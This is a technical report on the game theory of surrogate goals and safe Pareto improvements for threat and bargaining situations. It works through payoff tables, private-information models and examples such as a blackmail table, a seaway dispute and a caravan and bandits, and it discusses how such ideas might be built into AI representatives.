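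But an owner who can commit like this could order her robot to choose the second project without stealing, and Robot 2's best response would give her 5 every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may be able to resist such tricks even if it can't make more elaborate commitments, for instance because people resent unfair treatment or want a reputation for resisting coercion. They expect a reputation for going along with unilateral SPIs to be an advantage in most cases.

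The same objection applies to threats, since a target who can visibly commit to refusing before the threatener commits does not need a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal is more useful when the threatener has committed first or is already bound to ignore commitments to refuse.

### The surrogate goal in the running game

If the target in the running game adopts an ideal surrogate goal, or gives one to his representative, the threatener threatens the surrogate whenever she would have made the original threat. Carrying out either threat lowers her payoff by the same amount.

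| Target's plan | Threatener: execute if refused | Threatener: back down if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Refuse | treated as −10, −1; really 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both players treat this table as they would have treated the original, the target is never worse off and the threatener's payoffs don't change. This step uses only the assumption about isomorphic games, because the running game has no strictly dominated plans to delete.

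Let q now be the probability that the target refuses and the threatener then executes. (Until now, q was the chance of execution once he had refused.) The surrogate goal saves the target 10 units whenever this happens and nothing otherwise, so he gains

10q

on average. If he refuses one time in five and she has independently committed half the time, q is 1/10 and the surrogate goal is worth 1 unit to him.

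Every equilibrium of the running game, including both pure ones, has q = 0, because a clash requires at least one player to be wrong about the other.

A credible threat is necessary but not sufficient for the surrogate goal to help. If the threatener can reconsider after a refusal and cares only about the payoffs in the table, she backs down, and q is zero whatever the target believed. If she can't reconsider, q is still zero as long as the target correctly predicts what she has done. The surrogate goal helps when she is bound to execute the threat and he refuses anyway, for example because each side committed before learning about the other.

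DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a weaker solution concept, subjective equilibrium, that allows for such failures. Each player does what is best given their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the threatener can secretly arm the device from the earlier example. If the target is sure that she hasn't armed it, he will refuse. If she is sure that he will give in, she loses nothing by arming it. Each choice is a best reply to that player's beliefs, but the outcome is (−10, −1). Here q is 1, and the surrogate goal saves the target the full 10.

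Since 10q can't be negative, one can call the change safe without estimating q. But whether it is worth adopting may depend on q. If designing the goal and making it credible lowered the target's payoff by 0.05, he would need to expect a clash at least once in 200 disputes for the gain to offset that loss.

### A blackmail table with real and apparent payoffs

The debate on surrogate goals also includes a blackmail table in which the threatener uses a water gun and both sides act as if it were a real gun. In each cell, the first pair gives the real payoffs and the second gives the payoffs the players act on.

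| Target's plan | Threaten with water gun and commit | Bluff with water gun |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −1, −1; seems like −100, −20 | 0, 0; seems like 0, −5 |
| Give in | −10, 10; seems like −10, 7 | −10, 10; seems like −10, 7 |

In a clash, the target loses 1 instead of 100 and the threatener loses 1 instead of 20. The threatener also gains in the other three cells, because she loses less by using a water gun than by using a real one, so she has a reason to switch.

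The table assumes that by default, without the surrogate goal, the threatener never uses a water gun and the target never gives in to one. This assumption needs a justification, even though it sounds obvious, and the justification must not also rule out the threat with the real gun. The committed threat is only weakly dominated by the bluff. Both give the threatener the same payoff if the target gives in. If the target refuses, the apparent payoffs are −20 for the committed threat and −5 for the bluff, and the real payoffs of −1 and 0 give the same ranking.

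In a related example from the same debate, weak dominance rules out the target's unused option, because giving in only to real weapons is never worse for him than giving in to any weapon and is sometimes better. But anyone who accepts this argument should also accept it when it applies to the threatener.

This report adds the following check to the published arguments. It puts the original and surrogate threats into one version of the running game, set before the target adopts the surrogate goal. He can see which threat she makes but not whether she has committed to it, and all payoffs follow his original values.

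| Target's plan | Original threat, commit | Original threat, don't commit | Surrogate threat, commit | Surrogate threat, don't commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give in to either | −3, 3 | −3, 3 | −3, 3 | −3, 3 |
| Give in only to the original | −3, 3 | −3, 3 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Always refuse | −10, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Strict dominance eliminates no plans here. The threatener gets 3 from all four of her plans if the target gives in to either threat, so none of them strictly dominates another. The target's first two plans tie against the original threats, so neither strictly dominates the other. Refusing isn't strictly dominated either, because it is his best reply when the threatener hasn't committed.

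Deleting weakly dominated actions removes the surrogate actions, because giving in only to the original threat weakly dominates giving in to either, and each surrogate threat is weakly dominated by the corresponding original one. But the same round of deletion also removes the committed original threat, as it did when there was no surrogate. The target then faces only an uncommitted threatener, refuses, and gets 0, so there is no harm for the surrogate goal to deflect.

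Changing the order of deletion doesn't help. An uncommitted original threat gives the threatener her highest payoff in every row, so nothing ever weakly dominates it. Refusing is the target's unique best reply to that threat, so refusing is never weakly dominated either. As long as refusing remains, commitment is weakly dominated.

This inconsistency doesn't affect Oesterheld and Conitzer's own proofs, which use only strict dominance. But strict dominance couldn't have eliminated the surrogate threats here. For the change to leave the threatener no worse off, a successful surrogate threat must earn her at least as much as a successful original one. An original threat therefore can't be strictly better against a target who gives in to both.

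The simpler of the two solutions is to assume directly that nobody makes or gives in to surrogate threats by default. This is plausible for a threat involving something like a platinum sphere, which gives the target no reason to give in until he has adopted the surrogate goal. The comparison then only requires assuming that both sides play the surrogate version as they would have played the original. This leaves open whether the threatener would commit in the original game.

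The other way to remove the inconsistency is to give the threatener a small reason to commit. If being committed brings her 0.01 in reputation, eliminating weakly dominated actions removes the surrogate actions but leaves the committed original threat. The game then also has an equilibrium in which the target refuses with probability 0.01 and she commits with probability 0.3. The probability of a clash is 0.003, so the surrogate goal would be worth 0.03 to him. The inconsistency disappears only because the threatener now has a motive that the original payoffs did not include.

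### Renegotiating a clash

Some later work on SPIs drops the surrogate goal and changes the outcome of a clash directly. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory might instead accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

Renegotiation programs implement this. Each contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. When two such programs interact, they compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If both rules replace it with the same improvement, the programs carry that out. Otherwise, they play the defaults.

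DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, so players don't need to refuse renegotiation to protect their bargaining position. This assumes that players don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that when no renegotiation takes place, the other program responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to that program's default.

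The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem and suggest that a player could accept whatever improvement the other side demands, provided no further safe improvement is possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee each player a minimum payoff without requiring this concession. Each player's program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the set the other program specifies. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, the guaranteed minimum is that player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

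In the running game, the efficient outcomes range from (0, 0) to (−3, 3), so the guaranteed minimum is −3 for the target and 0 for the threatener. After a clash, both players do better with (−3, 0) than with (−10, −1). An ideal surrogate goal would instead give (0, −1), which is better for the target but worse for the threatener. But if the players always settled at (−3, 0) after a clash, refusing would never leave the target worse off than giving in. The result therefore depends on the target not becoming more willing to refuse.

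Threats are credible in this model because each player takes the action its program outputs. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is idealised. It assumes that players join the program game and can read each other's source code precisely.

### Token games, payments and burned utility

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the target's representative really cares about it, which is hard to check from outside. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* avoids this problem with token games, in which the players themselves choose between labels that mean nothing on their own. The players agree beforehand which lottery over real actions follows each pair of labels, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept to the agreement.

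In one example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Once strictly dominated actions are deleted, each country can either send its navy to occupy the disputed part or claim it by announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the token game, the payoffs of 2, −10, 5 and 0 become 3.2, −4, 5 and 2. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the two games are isomorphic.

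The payoff of −4 comes from a coin toss. Half the time both countries make announcements, and half the time they fight the original war. If the coin comes up for war, both would rather not fight. But if they expected to avoid the war, the token game would no longer resemble the original, and the reason to expect them to play both games the same way would be gone. So the scheme removes the need to verify anyone's motives, but it still relies on a commitment to fight a war that neither side wants once the coin has landed.

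Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games by letting players also commit to destroy some of their own payoff, which they call burning utility, or to pay each other. Burning utility can help by letting players match the original game's structure at payoffs they couldn't otherwise reach, but payments help more. In tests on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player, token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods and with larger gains.

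However, their results imply that the running game has no SPI through token games, even with burning or payments. The outcomes (0, 0) and (−3, 3) already have the highest total payoff, so neither can change without making a player worse off. Because the rules allow only a rescaling of each player's payoffs, fixing these two outcomes fixes the rest, including the payoffs in a clash. A surrogate goal avoids this limit because the representative's payoff can stay at −10 while the target's own payoff rises to 0.

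Sauerberg and Oesterheld's last extension does apply. The players can sell an outsider a contract that pays out when the token game ends badly. In the running example, it would pay 11 units if the token game ended in a clash. The threatener would then back down in reality. The target would pay the contract holder 10 units and the threatener would pay the holder 1, so both players would have the same net payoffs as if the threatener had executed the threat. An outsider who thought a clash had a one-in-ten chance would pay up to 1.1 units for the contract. If the players sold it at that price and split the proceeds equally, each would gain 0.55 whatever happened.

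Here too, both players must keep a promise they would rather break, but the promise is now to pay money instead of to carry out a threat. Debts are usually easier to enforce than threats, but a court might well refuse to enforce a debt that arose from extortion.

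## What surrogate goals achieve when the threat may not be credible

A surrogate goal helps when the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat and the target refuses anyway. In the running game, the threatener backs down if she is not committed, nothing later depends on what she does, and both players know her payoffs. The target can then safely refuse.

An ideal surrogate goal doesn't change this. It gives her a second threat that would hurt her just as much to carry out, and she would back down from that one too, so he refuses both and the payoffs stay at 0. If he had to give up anything to adopt the goal, he would end up worse off by that amount.

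He could also end up much worse off. Suppose his surrogate goal is to prevent the threatener from burning her own money, which would hurt her as much as carrying out an attack on him. She can hand banknotes to an agent with irrevocable instructions to burn them if he refuses and return them if he pays, but no agent would accept similar instructions to attack him. Before he adopted the goal, she could only threaten to attack, which was not credible, so he paid nothing. Now she can credibly threaten to burn the money, which his representative treats as a loss of 10, so he pays 3.

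### When only the threatener knows whether she would execute

Baumann's 2019 model of private information makes execution possible again without assuming that the threatener can commit. It replaces her known loss C with θ, her payoff from executing, which only she knows. θ is negative if executing only brings her a loss, and positive if she expects to gain more in reputation than she loses.

After a refusal she executes if θ is at least 0, since backing down gives her 0. The target doesn't know θ, but he knows how likely its possible values are. He gives in if

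R < P(θ ≥ 0) · T.

In the running game, the threshold is still 3/10, but the chance of execution now comes from threateners with θ above zero, who want to execute, rather than from a plan that the threatener would want to drop. The threat therefore survives backward induction. These threateners are like the tough ones in Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, and the target can't tell them apart from those who are bluffing.

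The model also assumes that a threatener with a positive θ will still spare a target who pays. This is more plausible if she wants a reputation for punishing refusals than if she enjoys hurting him.

Suppose θ follows a normal distribution with mean −0.8 and variance 1. About 21 per cent of threateners then have a θ of at least 0. The target refuses, because refusing lowers his payoff by 2.1 on average and giving in lowers it by 3. Threateners carry out the threat after roughly one refusal in five, although both sides know the odds and neither has made a mistake. If every threatener very slightly preferred threatening the surrogate goal to threatening the original one, the target would avoid the full loss of 2.1 by adopting the surrogate goal.

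If the target judges the odds correctly, a surrogate goal can't save him more than 3 in this game, because he would give in if he expected to lose more than that by refusing. Even if T were 300, he would refuse only when the chance of the threat being carried out was below one per cent, so his expected loss would be at most 3. Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal may well be worthwhile if T is large, but a large T makes it much more valuable only if the target underestimates that chance or something prevents him from giving in.

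### The gain and the bargaining loss

To add a surrogate goal, Baumann gives the threatener two private payoffs, θO for executing the original threat and θS for executing the surrogate threat. By his original values, the target loses T if the original threat is executed and nothing if the surrogate threat is. Baumann assumes that the threatener believes the surrogate goal is real and threatens whichever goal she would rather harm, which is the surrogate if θS is greater than θO.

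Let p be the probability that she carries out her threat. Without the surrogate goal, the target loses pT on average. With it, a fraction P(θS > θO) of the threats fall on the surrogate, and those do him no harm. He therefore gains

p · T · P(θS > θO).

But a threatener who can pick the better of two threats also has less to lose from a breakdown, which strengthens her in bargaining. Baumann estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution, which gave a payment of (T − C)/2 when the threat was binding. He scales the fallback by a number α between 0 and 1 that represents how credible the threat is, so the fallback becomes α(−T, −C). The solution then maximises

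(αT − R)(αC + R),

which gives R = α(T − C)/2.

With θ in place of −C, the payment is α(T + θ)/2, so it rises by α(θS − θO)/2 if she switches to the surrogate threat. For example, if α is 1/2 and the switch reduces her loss from 1 to 0.4, the payment rises from 2.25 to 2.4. She switches only if θS is higher, so the target's expected bargaining loss is

α · E[(θS − θO)⁺]/2,

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

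In Baumann's example, θO and θS are independent and normal with variance 1, and the mean of θS is higher by μ. A larger μ makes the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten. The difference θS − θO then has mean μ and variance 2, so

P(θS > θO) = Φ(μ/√2)

and

E[(θS − θO)⁺] = μΦ(μ/√2) + √2 φ(μ/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. The table applies these formulas to T = 10, p = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

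| μ | Chance that she threatens the surrogate | Gain to target | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The bargaining loss is above zero even when μ = 0, because a threatener who can choose between two threats with the same average payoff does better on average than one who has only one. Raising μ from 0 to 1 deflects another 26 per cent of threats, while raising it from 1 to 2 deflects only 16 per cent more and adds more to the bargaining loss than the first increase did. With p = 0.1, μ = 1 is the best of the three values for the target, but if p were 0.4, μ = 2 would be better.

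Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this trade-off in general terms. Without private information, the target would need to make the surrogate goal only infinitesimally more attractive to threaten than the original. With private information, some threateners will still prefer to threaten the original goal, and the target can get more of them to switch only by making the surrogate threat more attractive to all of them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the target could also steer threats by making the representative less willing to give in to original threats. But the representative would then also be less willing to give in to threateners who haven't noticed the surrogate goal, and they might execute the original threat.

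In the normal example, a surrogate goal always leaves the target better off if μ is low enough. Baumann's further conclusion, that for some values of T, p and α no surrogate goal would be worthwhile, however attractive or unattractive it was to threaten, therefore isn't quite right. If p were 0.025, a goal with μ = 0 would leave the target 0.02 worse off, but one with μ = −1 would leave him 0.01 better off. A threatener rarely prefers such an unattractive surrogate, and when she does, she usually gains little by switching. But a small fixed loss from adopting the goal would outweigh the target's gain.

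The bargaining loss is less well supported than the gain. It depends on each threatener getting a payment that varies with her own θ, which only she knows. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies bargaining where both sides know that disagreement is inefficient but the payoffs from disagreement are private. If the efficient agreements lie on a straight line, as they do when the players bargain over a transferable payment, the outcome of a procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement can't depend on those private payoffs.

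In the threat game, if threateners with a higher θ received larger payments and the talks never failed, every threatener would claim to have the highest θ. So either all of them get the same payment, or some talks must fail so that exaggerating is risky. Baumann calls the right fallback "debatable" and is mainly interested in the direction of the effect, so his formula is best read as a rough average.

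### When the surrogate goal makes the threat more credible

Baumann holds p and α fixed when the target adopts the surrogate goal. He also sets the mean of θO to zero. This doesn't affect his two formulas, which depend only on the gap between θS and θO, but it does affect whether the threatener would execute the threat, which depends on whether θ is at least zero. The calculations in this part are this report's own.

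Let θO and θS be independent, each with mean −0.8 and variance 1, so that the surrogate threat is on average as unattractive to execute as the original. A threatener with only the original threat would execute it with probability 0.21. A threatener who can choose between the two backs down only if both θO and θS are negative, which has probability 0.788², or 0.62. At least one threat is therefore worth executing with probability 0.38.

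If each threatener threatens the goal she would rather harm, the chance of execution after a refusal is 0.38 whichever threat she makes, which is above the running game's threshold of 0.3. The target's representative treats both threats as a loss of 10, so refusing now seems to mean an average loss of 3.8, and he gives in.

| | Chance of execution if refused | Target's choice | Target's average loss |
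|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 0.21 | Refuse | 2.1 |
| Independent surrogate goal | 0.38 | Give in | 3 |

The surrogate goal prevents every execution but leaves the target 0.9 worse off. With p and α both fixed at 0.21, Baumann's formulas give a gain of 1.06 and a bargaining loss of 0.06, so they would have predicted an improvement. The threatener's average payoff rises from 0.12 to 3, so the change is not a safe Pareto improvement, even though neither the average cost of executing nor the way the target responds has changed.

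The formula would also overstate the gain if the target somehow kept refusing, because it multiplies the chance of execution by the chance that the threatener prefers the surrogate, as if the two were independent. A threatener willing to execute the original threat must have an unusually high θO, so her θS is probably lower. In this example, the surrogate deflects only about 11 per cent of the original executions, not half, and a target who kept refusing would gain 0.22 instead of 1.06.

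The outcome depends heavily on how closely the two private numbers are correlated. If their correlation is above about 0.71, the chance of execution stays below 0.3 and the target keeps refusing. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 0.26, half the executions fall on the surrogate, and the target's average loss drops from 2.1 to 1.3. If θS always equals θO plus a tiny amount, the target loses nothing.

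If that extra amount is 0.28 instead of tiny, the chance of execution passes 0.3 and the target pays 3. Making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten, which is Baumann's remedy for private information, can therefore improve the target's position up to a point and then suddenly worsen it. Making the surrogate goal less attractive to threaten doesn't help much. If θO and θS are independent again and the surrogate threat is on average 1 unit worse for the threatener than the original, the target can keep refusing, but he saves only 0.03.

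The sudden jump comes from the fixed demand of 3. If the payment is negotiable, the same effect is gradual. Suppose α equals the chance of execution and C is 1. Raising α from 0.21 to 0.38 raises the Nash payment from 0.95 to 1.70. If T were 300, the same increase in α would raise the payment by about 25, while Baumann's bargaining loss, with α fixed at 0.21, would still be 0.06. A large T therefore doesn't clearly favor a surrogate goal, because it also increases what the target loses if the goal makes threats more credible.

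### What threatener-neutrality has to cover

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He recommends staying as close to neutral as possible, because a friendly goal helps threateners gain resources and a hostile one gives them a reason to punish the target for adopting it. They would direct the punishment at what the target originally values, since only that could deter the target while it is still deciding whether to adopt the goal.

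Neutrality most obviously requires that the original and surrogate threats cost the threatener the same to carry out. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios for language models in which the two threats cost the same amount of money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The original threat is to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum of its own money.

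But the company could also face a lawsuit for spreading rumours, and probably wouldn't for burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues labelled 69 of the 101 original threats as immoral to execute, a category that includes breaking the law or social norms. In many of these cases, a surrogate threat with the same cost would be less risky to carry out, which would make it more attractive and more credible. Baumann makes the same point about his platinum sphere, since threatening someone's life is illegal.

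Reputation can favour either the original threat or the surrogate one. A threatener who burns money after a refusal shows future targets that she is willing to lose money, but not that she is willing to hurt anyone. If most of them have no surrogate goal, executing the original threat may do more for her reputation. If many targets have the same surrogate goal, burning money may build just as good a reputation with less risk of arrest.

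Third parties complicate the comparison further. Alice's relatives also want her to stay alive, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her. The threatener may therefore prefer the original threat. Baumann suggests that people with similar original goals should have similar surrogate goals, but he sees no obvious way for them to coordinate on which ones. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the original threat would draw in a third player and the surrogate would not, it may be unclear what counts as the same response to both.

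The two threats should also be equally easy to commit to. In the banknote example, the escrow agent made the surrogate threat credible even though the threatener would lose the same amount by carrying out either threat. In general, a threatener can probably find more people willing to commit to a harmless act than to a violent crime, and a court is more likely to enforce a commitment to the harmless act. If the surrogate goal equalizes only the threatener's losses and not the available commitments, it could replace a threat that isn't credible with one that is.

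The threatener might also threaten both goals at once. If the target's representative adds the two harms together, the total harm to the target seems to be 20. The threshold for giving in then drops from 3/10 to 3/20, so a chance of 0.21 is enough to make him pay 3. Baumann warns that threateners who want to raise the stakes may do this. He suggests making the surrogate's disvalue depend on the sphere's size, so that threateners make bigger spheres instead of adding a death threat. This protects the original goal, but it preserves the bargaining position only if the representative also limits how much worse a bigger sphere can be.

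These conditions can change over time and differ between threateners. Better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or a shortage could make them prohibitively expensive. Baumann therefore proposes a "surrogate goal function" that assigns a different surrogate goal to each set of circumstances, so that the original and surrogate goals remain equally vulnerable. In the calculations above, this would mean keeping the correlation between θO and θS close to 1. A surrogate threat that requires much the same equipment and allies as the original is probably better than one that only has the same average cost.

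The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda defines a related property, concession equivalence, which requires the target to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an "equally credible" original threat that would cost the threatener k times as much to execute. Setting k slightly above 1 compensates the threatener for the risk that the target won't take the surrogate threat as seriously as promised.

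A target can satisfy this definition and still lose by adopting the goal. With independent θO and θS, he always gives in if the chance of execution is above 0.3. He treats equally credible threats equally, but he gives in more often with the surrogate goal because more threats are credible. The agenda calls a concession-equivalent policy an SPI provided all else stays fixed. If credibility depends on the threatener's private preferences rather than on commitment, adopting the surrogate goal may itself violate that condition.

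Oesterheld and colleagues keep credibility fixed in a similar way. One of their methods first prompts a language model to translate a surrogate threat into the corresponding original threat, then uses another prompt to get a decision. They tell the translating model not to change how credible the threat is or whether the threatener might be bluffing. This is sensible for testing whether the target responds equally to equivalent threats, but it can't show whether real threateners would be equally likely to carry out both kinds. They propose future experiments to measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing that.

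### When the threatener is unsure about the surrogate goal

The threatener may also know her own costs but be unsure how vulnerable the target is. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, treats this separately from private information because both players know how uncertain the estimates are. His single measure of vulnerability can include how much the target cares about a goal, the cost of executing a threat against that goal, and how likely third parties are to punish the threatener.

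Let Xi and Xs be the threatener's estimates of the vulnerability of the initial and surrogate goals, and let U(x) be her utility from threatening a target with vulnerability x. She threatens the surrogate only if

E[U(Xs)] > E[U(Xi)].

If U is linear, she picks the goal with the higher average vulnerability. If she is averse to risk, the surrogate goal has to be more vulnerable on average to make up for her greater uncertainty about it.

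This premium can be large. Baumann considers U(x) = 1 − 1/x, where a nearly invulnerable target is very bad for her and extra vulnerability soon stops mattering. He assumes that both estimates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, with means μi and μs and variances σi² and σs². She then threatens the surrogate only if

μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2.

Suppose the threatener knows that the vulnerability of the original goal is exactly 1, so μi and σi are both 0. If σs is 1, μs must be above 0.5, so the surrogate must be at least 2.7 times as vulnerable on average before she will threaten it. If σs is 2, it must be about 55 times as vulnerable on average. Baumann notes that the target can probably influence the average more easily than the uncertainty, which comes from the threatener's own estimate. But he doesn't claim that real threateners have utility functions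 like this one.

In the running game, whether the threatener would use a surrogate threat that might fail depends on whether her original threat would work. If the target would certainly give in to the original threat, she gets 3 by making it. A surrogate threat with a 90 per cent chance of working would give her only 2.7 on average if a failed threat brought her nothing, so she keeps the original. If the target would refuse the original threat and she would then back down, even a small chance of success makes the surrogate worth trying.

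### Why private information weakens precommitment

According to the argument from precommitment, subgame perfection can be set aside because players can bind themselves to their plans in advance. This works less well when payoffs are private, for a reason raised in the debate on surrogate goals. An agent can bind her future self, but usually not the people she might have been with different payoffs. The target doesn't know which payoffs she has, so his decision depends on what she would do under each possibility.

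Suppose there are three kinds of threatener. The first kind would get a payoff of 1 from carrying out either the original threat or the harmless surrogate threat. The second kind would get −1 from carrying out the original, because she fears prosecution, but 1 from carrying out the surrogate. The third kind would get −1 from carrying out either.

| Kind of threatener | Share | Executing the original | Executing the surrogate |
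|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 20% | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 60% | −1 | −1 |

Without a surrogate goal, only the first kind of threatener carries out the threat, so the target refuses and loses 2 on average. If he adopted the goal and every threatener switched to the surrogate threat, both the first and second kinds would carry it out. The chance of execution would then be 40 per cent, and he would pay 3 rather than refuse. If he foresees this, he doesn't adopt the goal.

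An agreement could leave the target better off without hurting any threatener. If the second kind promised not to execute the surrogate threat, the chance of execution would stay at 20 per cent. The target would refuse, and the first kind would carry out the surrogate threat instead of the original. He would lose nothing instead of 2, and each kind of threatener would get what she gets without the surrogate goal. But the first kind can't make this promise for the second, and the second has no reason to keep it, since she gains 1 by executing after a refusal and would gain 3 if the target paid because he expected her to execute.

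A threatener who could bind herself before learning her type could commit to executing the surrogate threat only if she would also have executed the original. A manufacturer might do something similar for AI systems by building the same restriction into every copy before knowing who will use them or for what. Coordinating systems from different manufacturers would be much harder. If the threatener already knows her payoffs when she first considers committing, it is too late for the commitment to cover every type.

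Some commitments remain useful despite private information. A threatener with a θ of −2 can still arm a device that the target can see, and he will then give in regardless of what he believes about her preferences. But she can't by herself preserve the original chance of execution across all the threateners he might be facing. A surrogate goal must preserve that chance to leave the target's bargaining position unchanged.

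## Whether the target can credibly keep responding as before

A surrogate goal also works only if the target is committed to responding to surrogate threats as he would to original ones, and the payoff table assumes this commitment too. By his original values, the target gets 0 if he refuses a surrogate threat, whatever the threatener does, and −3 if he gives in. He would therefore like his representative to refuse every surrogate threat, and a threatener who expects this will go back to threatening what the target originally values.

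She doesn't need to be sure of it. Suppose she is committed to executing and he refuses one original threat in five. An original threat then earns her 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2 on average. A surrogate threat that would hurt her just as much to execute earns her the same if he responds in the same way, and less if there is any chance that he has become more defiant. Making surrogate threats less harmful for her to execute makes up for only small doubts about his response. If she sees a 10 per cent chance that he always refuses surrogate threats, she expects a refusal 28 per cent of the time. Even a surrogate threat that she could execute without any harm to herself would then earn her only 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 on average.

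### Pretended, disbelieved and verified goals

Baumann points out that threats depend on what the threatener believes about the target's goals, even if she is wrong. If the target only pretends to care about platinum spheres and she believes him, she will threaten to make one, and he can refuse without losing anything. Pretending would then be even better for him than really adopting the goal. But she may realise he is pretending and threaten his life instead. And a threatener who has made a sphere and gained nothing by it has good reason to warn others.

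The threatener may also wrongly believe that the target's surrogate goal is a ruse and threaten his life. Baumann notes that he still cares about staying alive, so he responds to her threat and is no worse off than he would have been without the surrogate goal. This assumes that adopting the goal did not itself make him worse off or change how he responds to original threats.

So he needs to convince her, but adopting the goal changes his reasons for doing so. Before he adopts it, he wants everyone to know about it, but afterwards he truly wants nobody to make a sphere, and telling people about the goal may give them the idea. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. But someone who only meant to pretend would make the same announcement, so the threatener still has to find out whether he went through with the change.

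She also has to expect the goal to last. Baumann discusses an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that once the target really cares about spheres, he has a reason to repeat the trick and deflect threats from them onto another harmless goal. He may also want to delete the surrogate goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann answers that the target must commit to never changing his goals again, perhaps by caring about keeping them for its own sake, but admits that it isn't clear how to implement this.

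People usually learn what others care about by watching what they do. Someone who tries hard to avoid danger probably wants to stay alive. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour when nobody is making threats, so it leaves no such evidence. Baumann describes this as a tension between credibility and non-interference. The target could spend resources on the surrogate goal to show that he cares about it, say by campaigning for a ban on large platinum spheres. But the campaign would be a waste by his original values, and if it succeeded, the threatener might return to death threats.

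Baumann hopes advanced AI systems could avoid this trade-off. A threatener might be able to simulate the target faithfully, or developers might build systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Developers could also include the surrogate goal from the start, so that nobody has to verify a later change.

### The caravan and the bandits

Even a verified goal may not be enough if the target can still decide how hard to bargain. In an example from the debate on surrogate goals, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live. The trip earns 10. Each side spends 1 on food, but bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage instead. If the bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the remaining 8. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides.

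| Caravan | Bandits demand a share | Bandits leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the bandits demand a share and the caravan gives in. In others, they leave it alone because it would resist with probability r. Demanding earns them 3(1 − r) − 2r = 3 − 5r, so r must be at least 3/5 to keep them away. The example assumes the first equilibrium, since people who never rob anyone are unlikely to be bandits. It also assumes that the bandits always fight if the caravan resists, so their threat is credible.

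Now suppose they could also come unarmed. An unarmed demand tramples nothing and injures nobody.

| Caravan | Demand armed | Demand unarmed | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in to anyone | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| Give in only to armed bandits | 3, 3 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |

By default, a caravan wouldn't give in to unarmed bandits, so they wouldn't try to rob it. In the surrogate version, the caravan treats unarmed bandits as if they were armed. If both sides otherwise behave as before, a successful robbery gives each side 4 instead of 3, and an unsuccessful one gives payoffs of (9, −1) instead of (−2, −2). Both sides gain whenever the bandits make a demand, so this is a safe Pareto improvement.

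But the merchant and the bandit leader know about this arrangement when they choose their instructions. Suppose the caravan always treats armed and unarmed bandits alike, and the bandits always demand something.

| Merchant's instruction | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Coming unarmed is better for the bandits under either instruction. Against unarmed bandits, the merchant gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist and 4 by telling it to give in. In the only equilibrium, the bandits therefore come unarmed and the caravan resists. The bandits get −1, although they got 3 before anyone considered unarmed demands. The merchant has still kept his word, because a caravan that resists everyone treats armed and unarmed bandits alike.

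He can give this order even if some bandits still carry weapons. Let ε be the share who do. A caravan with orders to resist gets

9(1 − ε) − 2ε

on average, and one with orders to give in gets

4(1 − ε) + 3ε.

The first is larger by 5 − 10ε, so resisting is better as long as fewer than half the bandits are armed. The same calculation applies to the running game. If a share ε of committed threateners still make the original threat, a target who always refuses loses 10ε on average, compared with 3 if he always gives in. Refusing is better if ε is below 3/10. If the original threat would do 300 in harm instead of 10, refusing would be better only if more than 99 per cent of threateners had switched.

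If the bandits could earn 1 by farming, they would disband once caravans stopped paying, and the merchant would keep his 9. But the same incentives could drive away someone useful. Suppose the bandits are instead rangers who keep the forest free of monsters, and the merchant would get −1 if he travelled without them. Once caravans stop paying, the rangers leave for a payoff of 1 and the merchant stays at home with 0, whereas both got 3 before.

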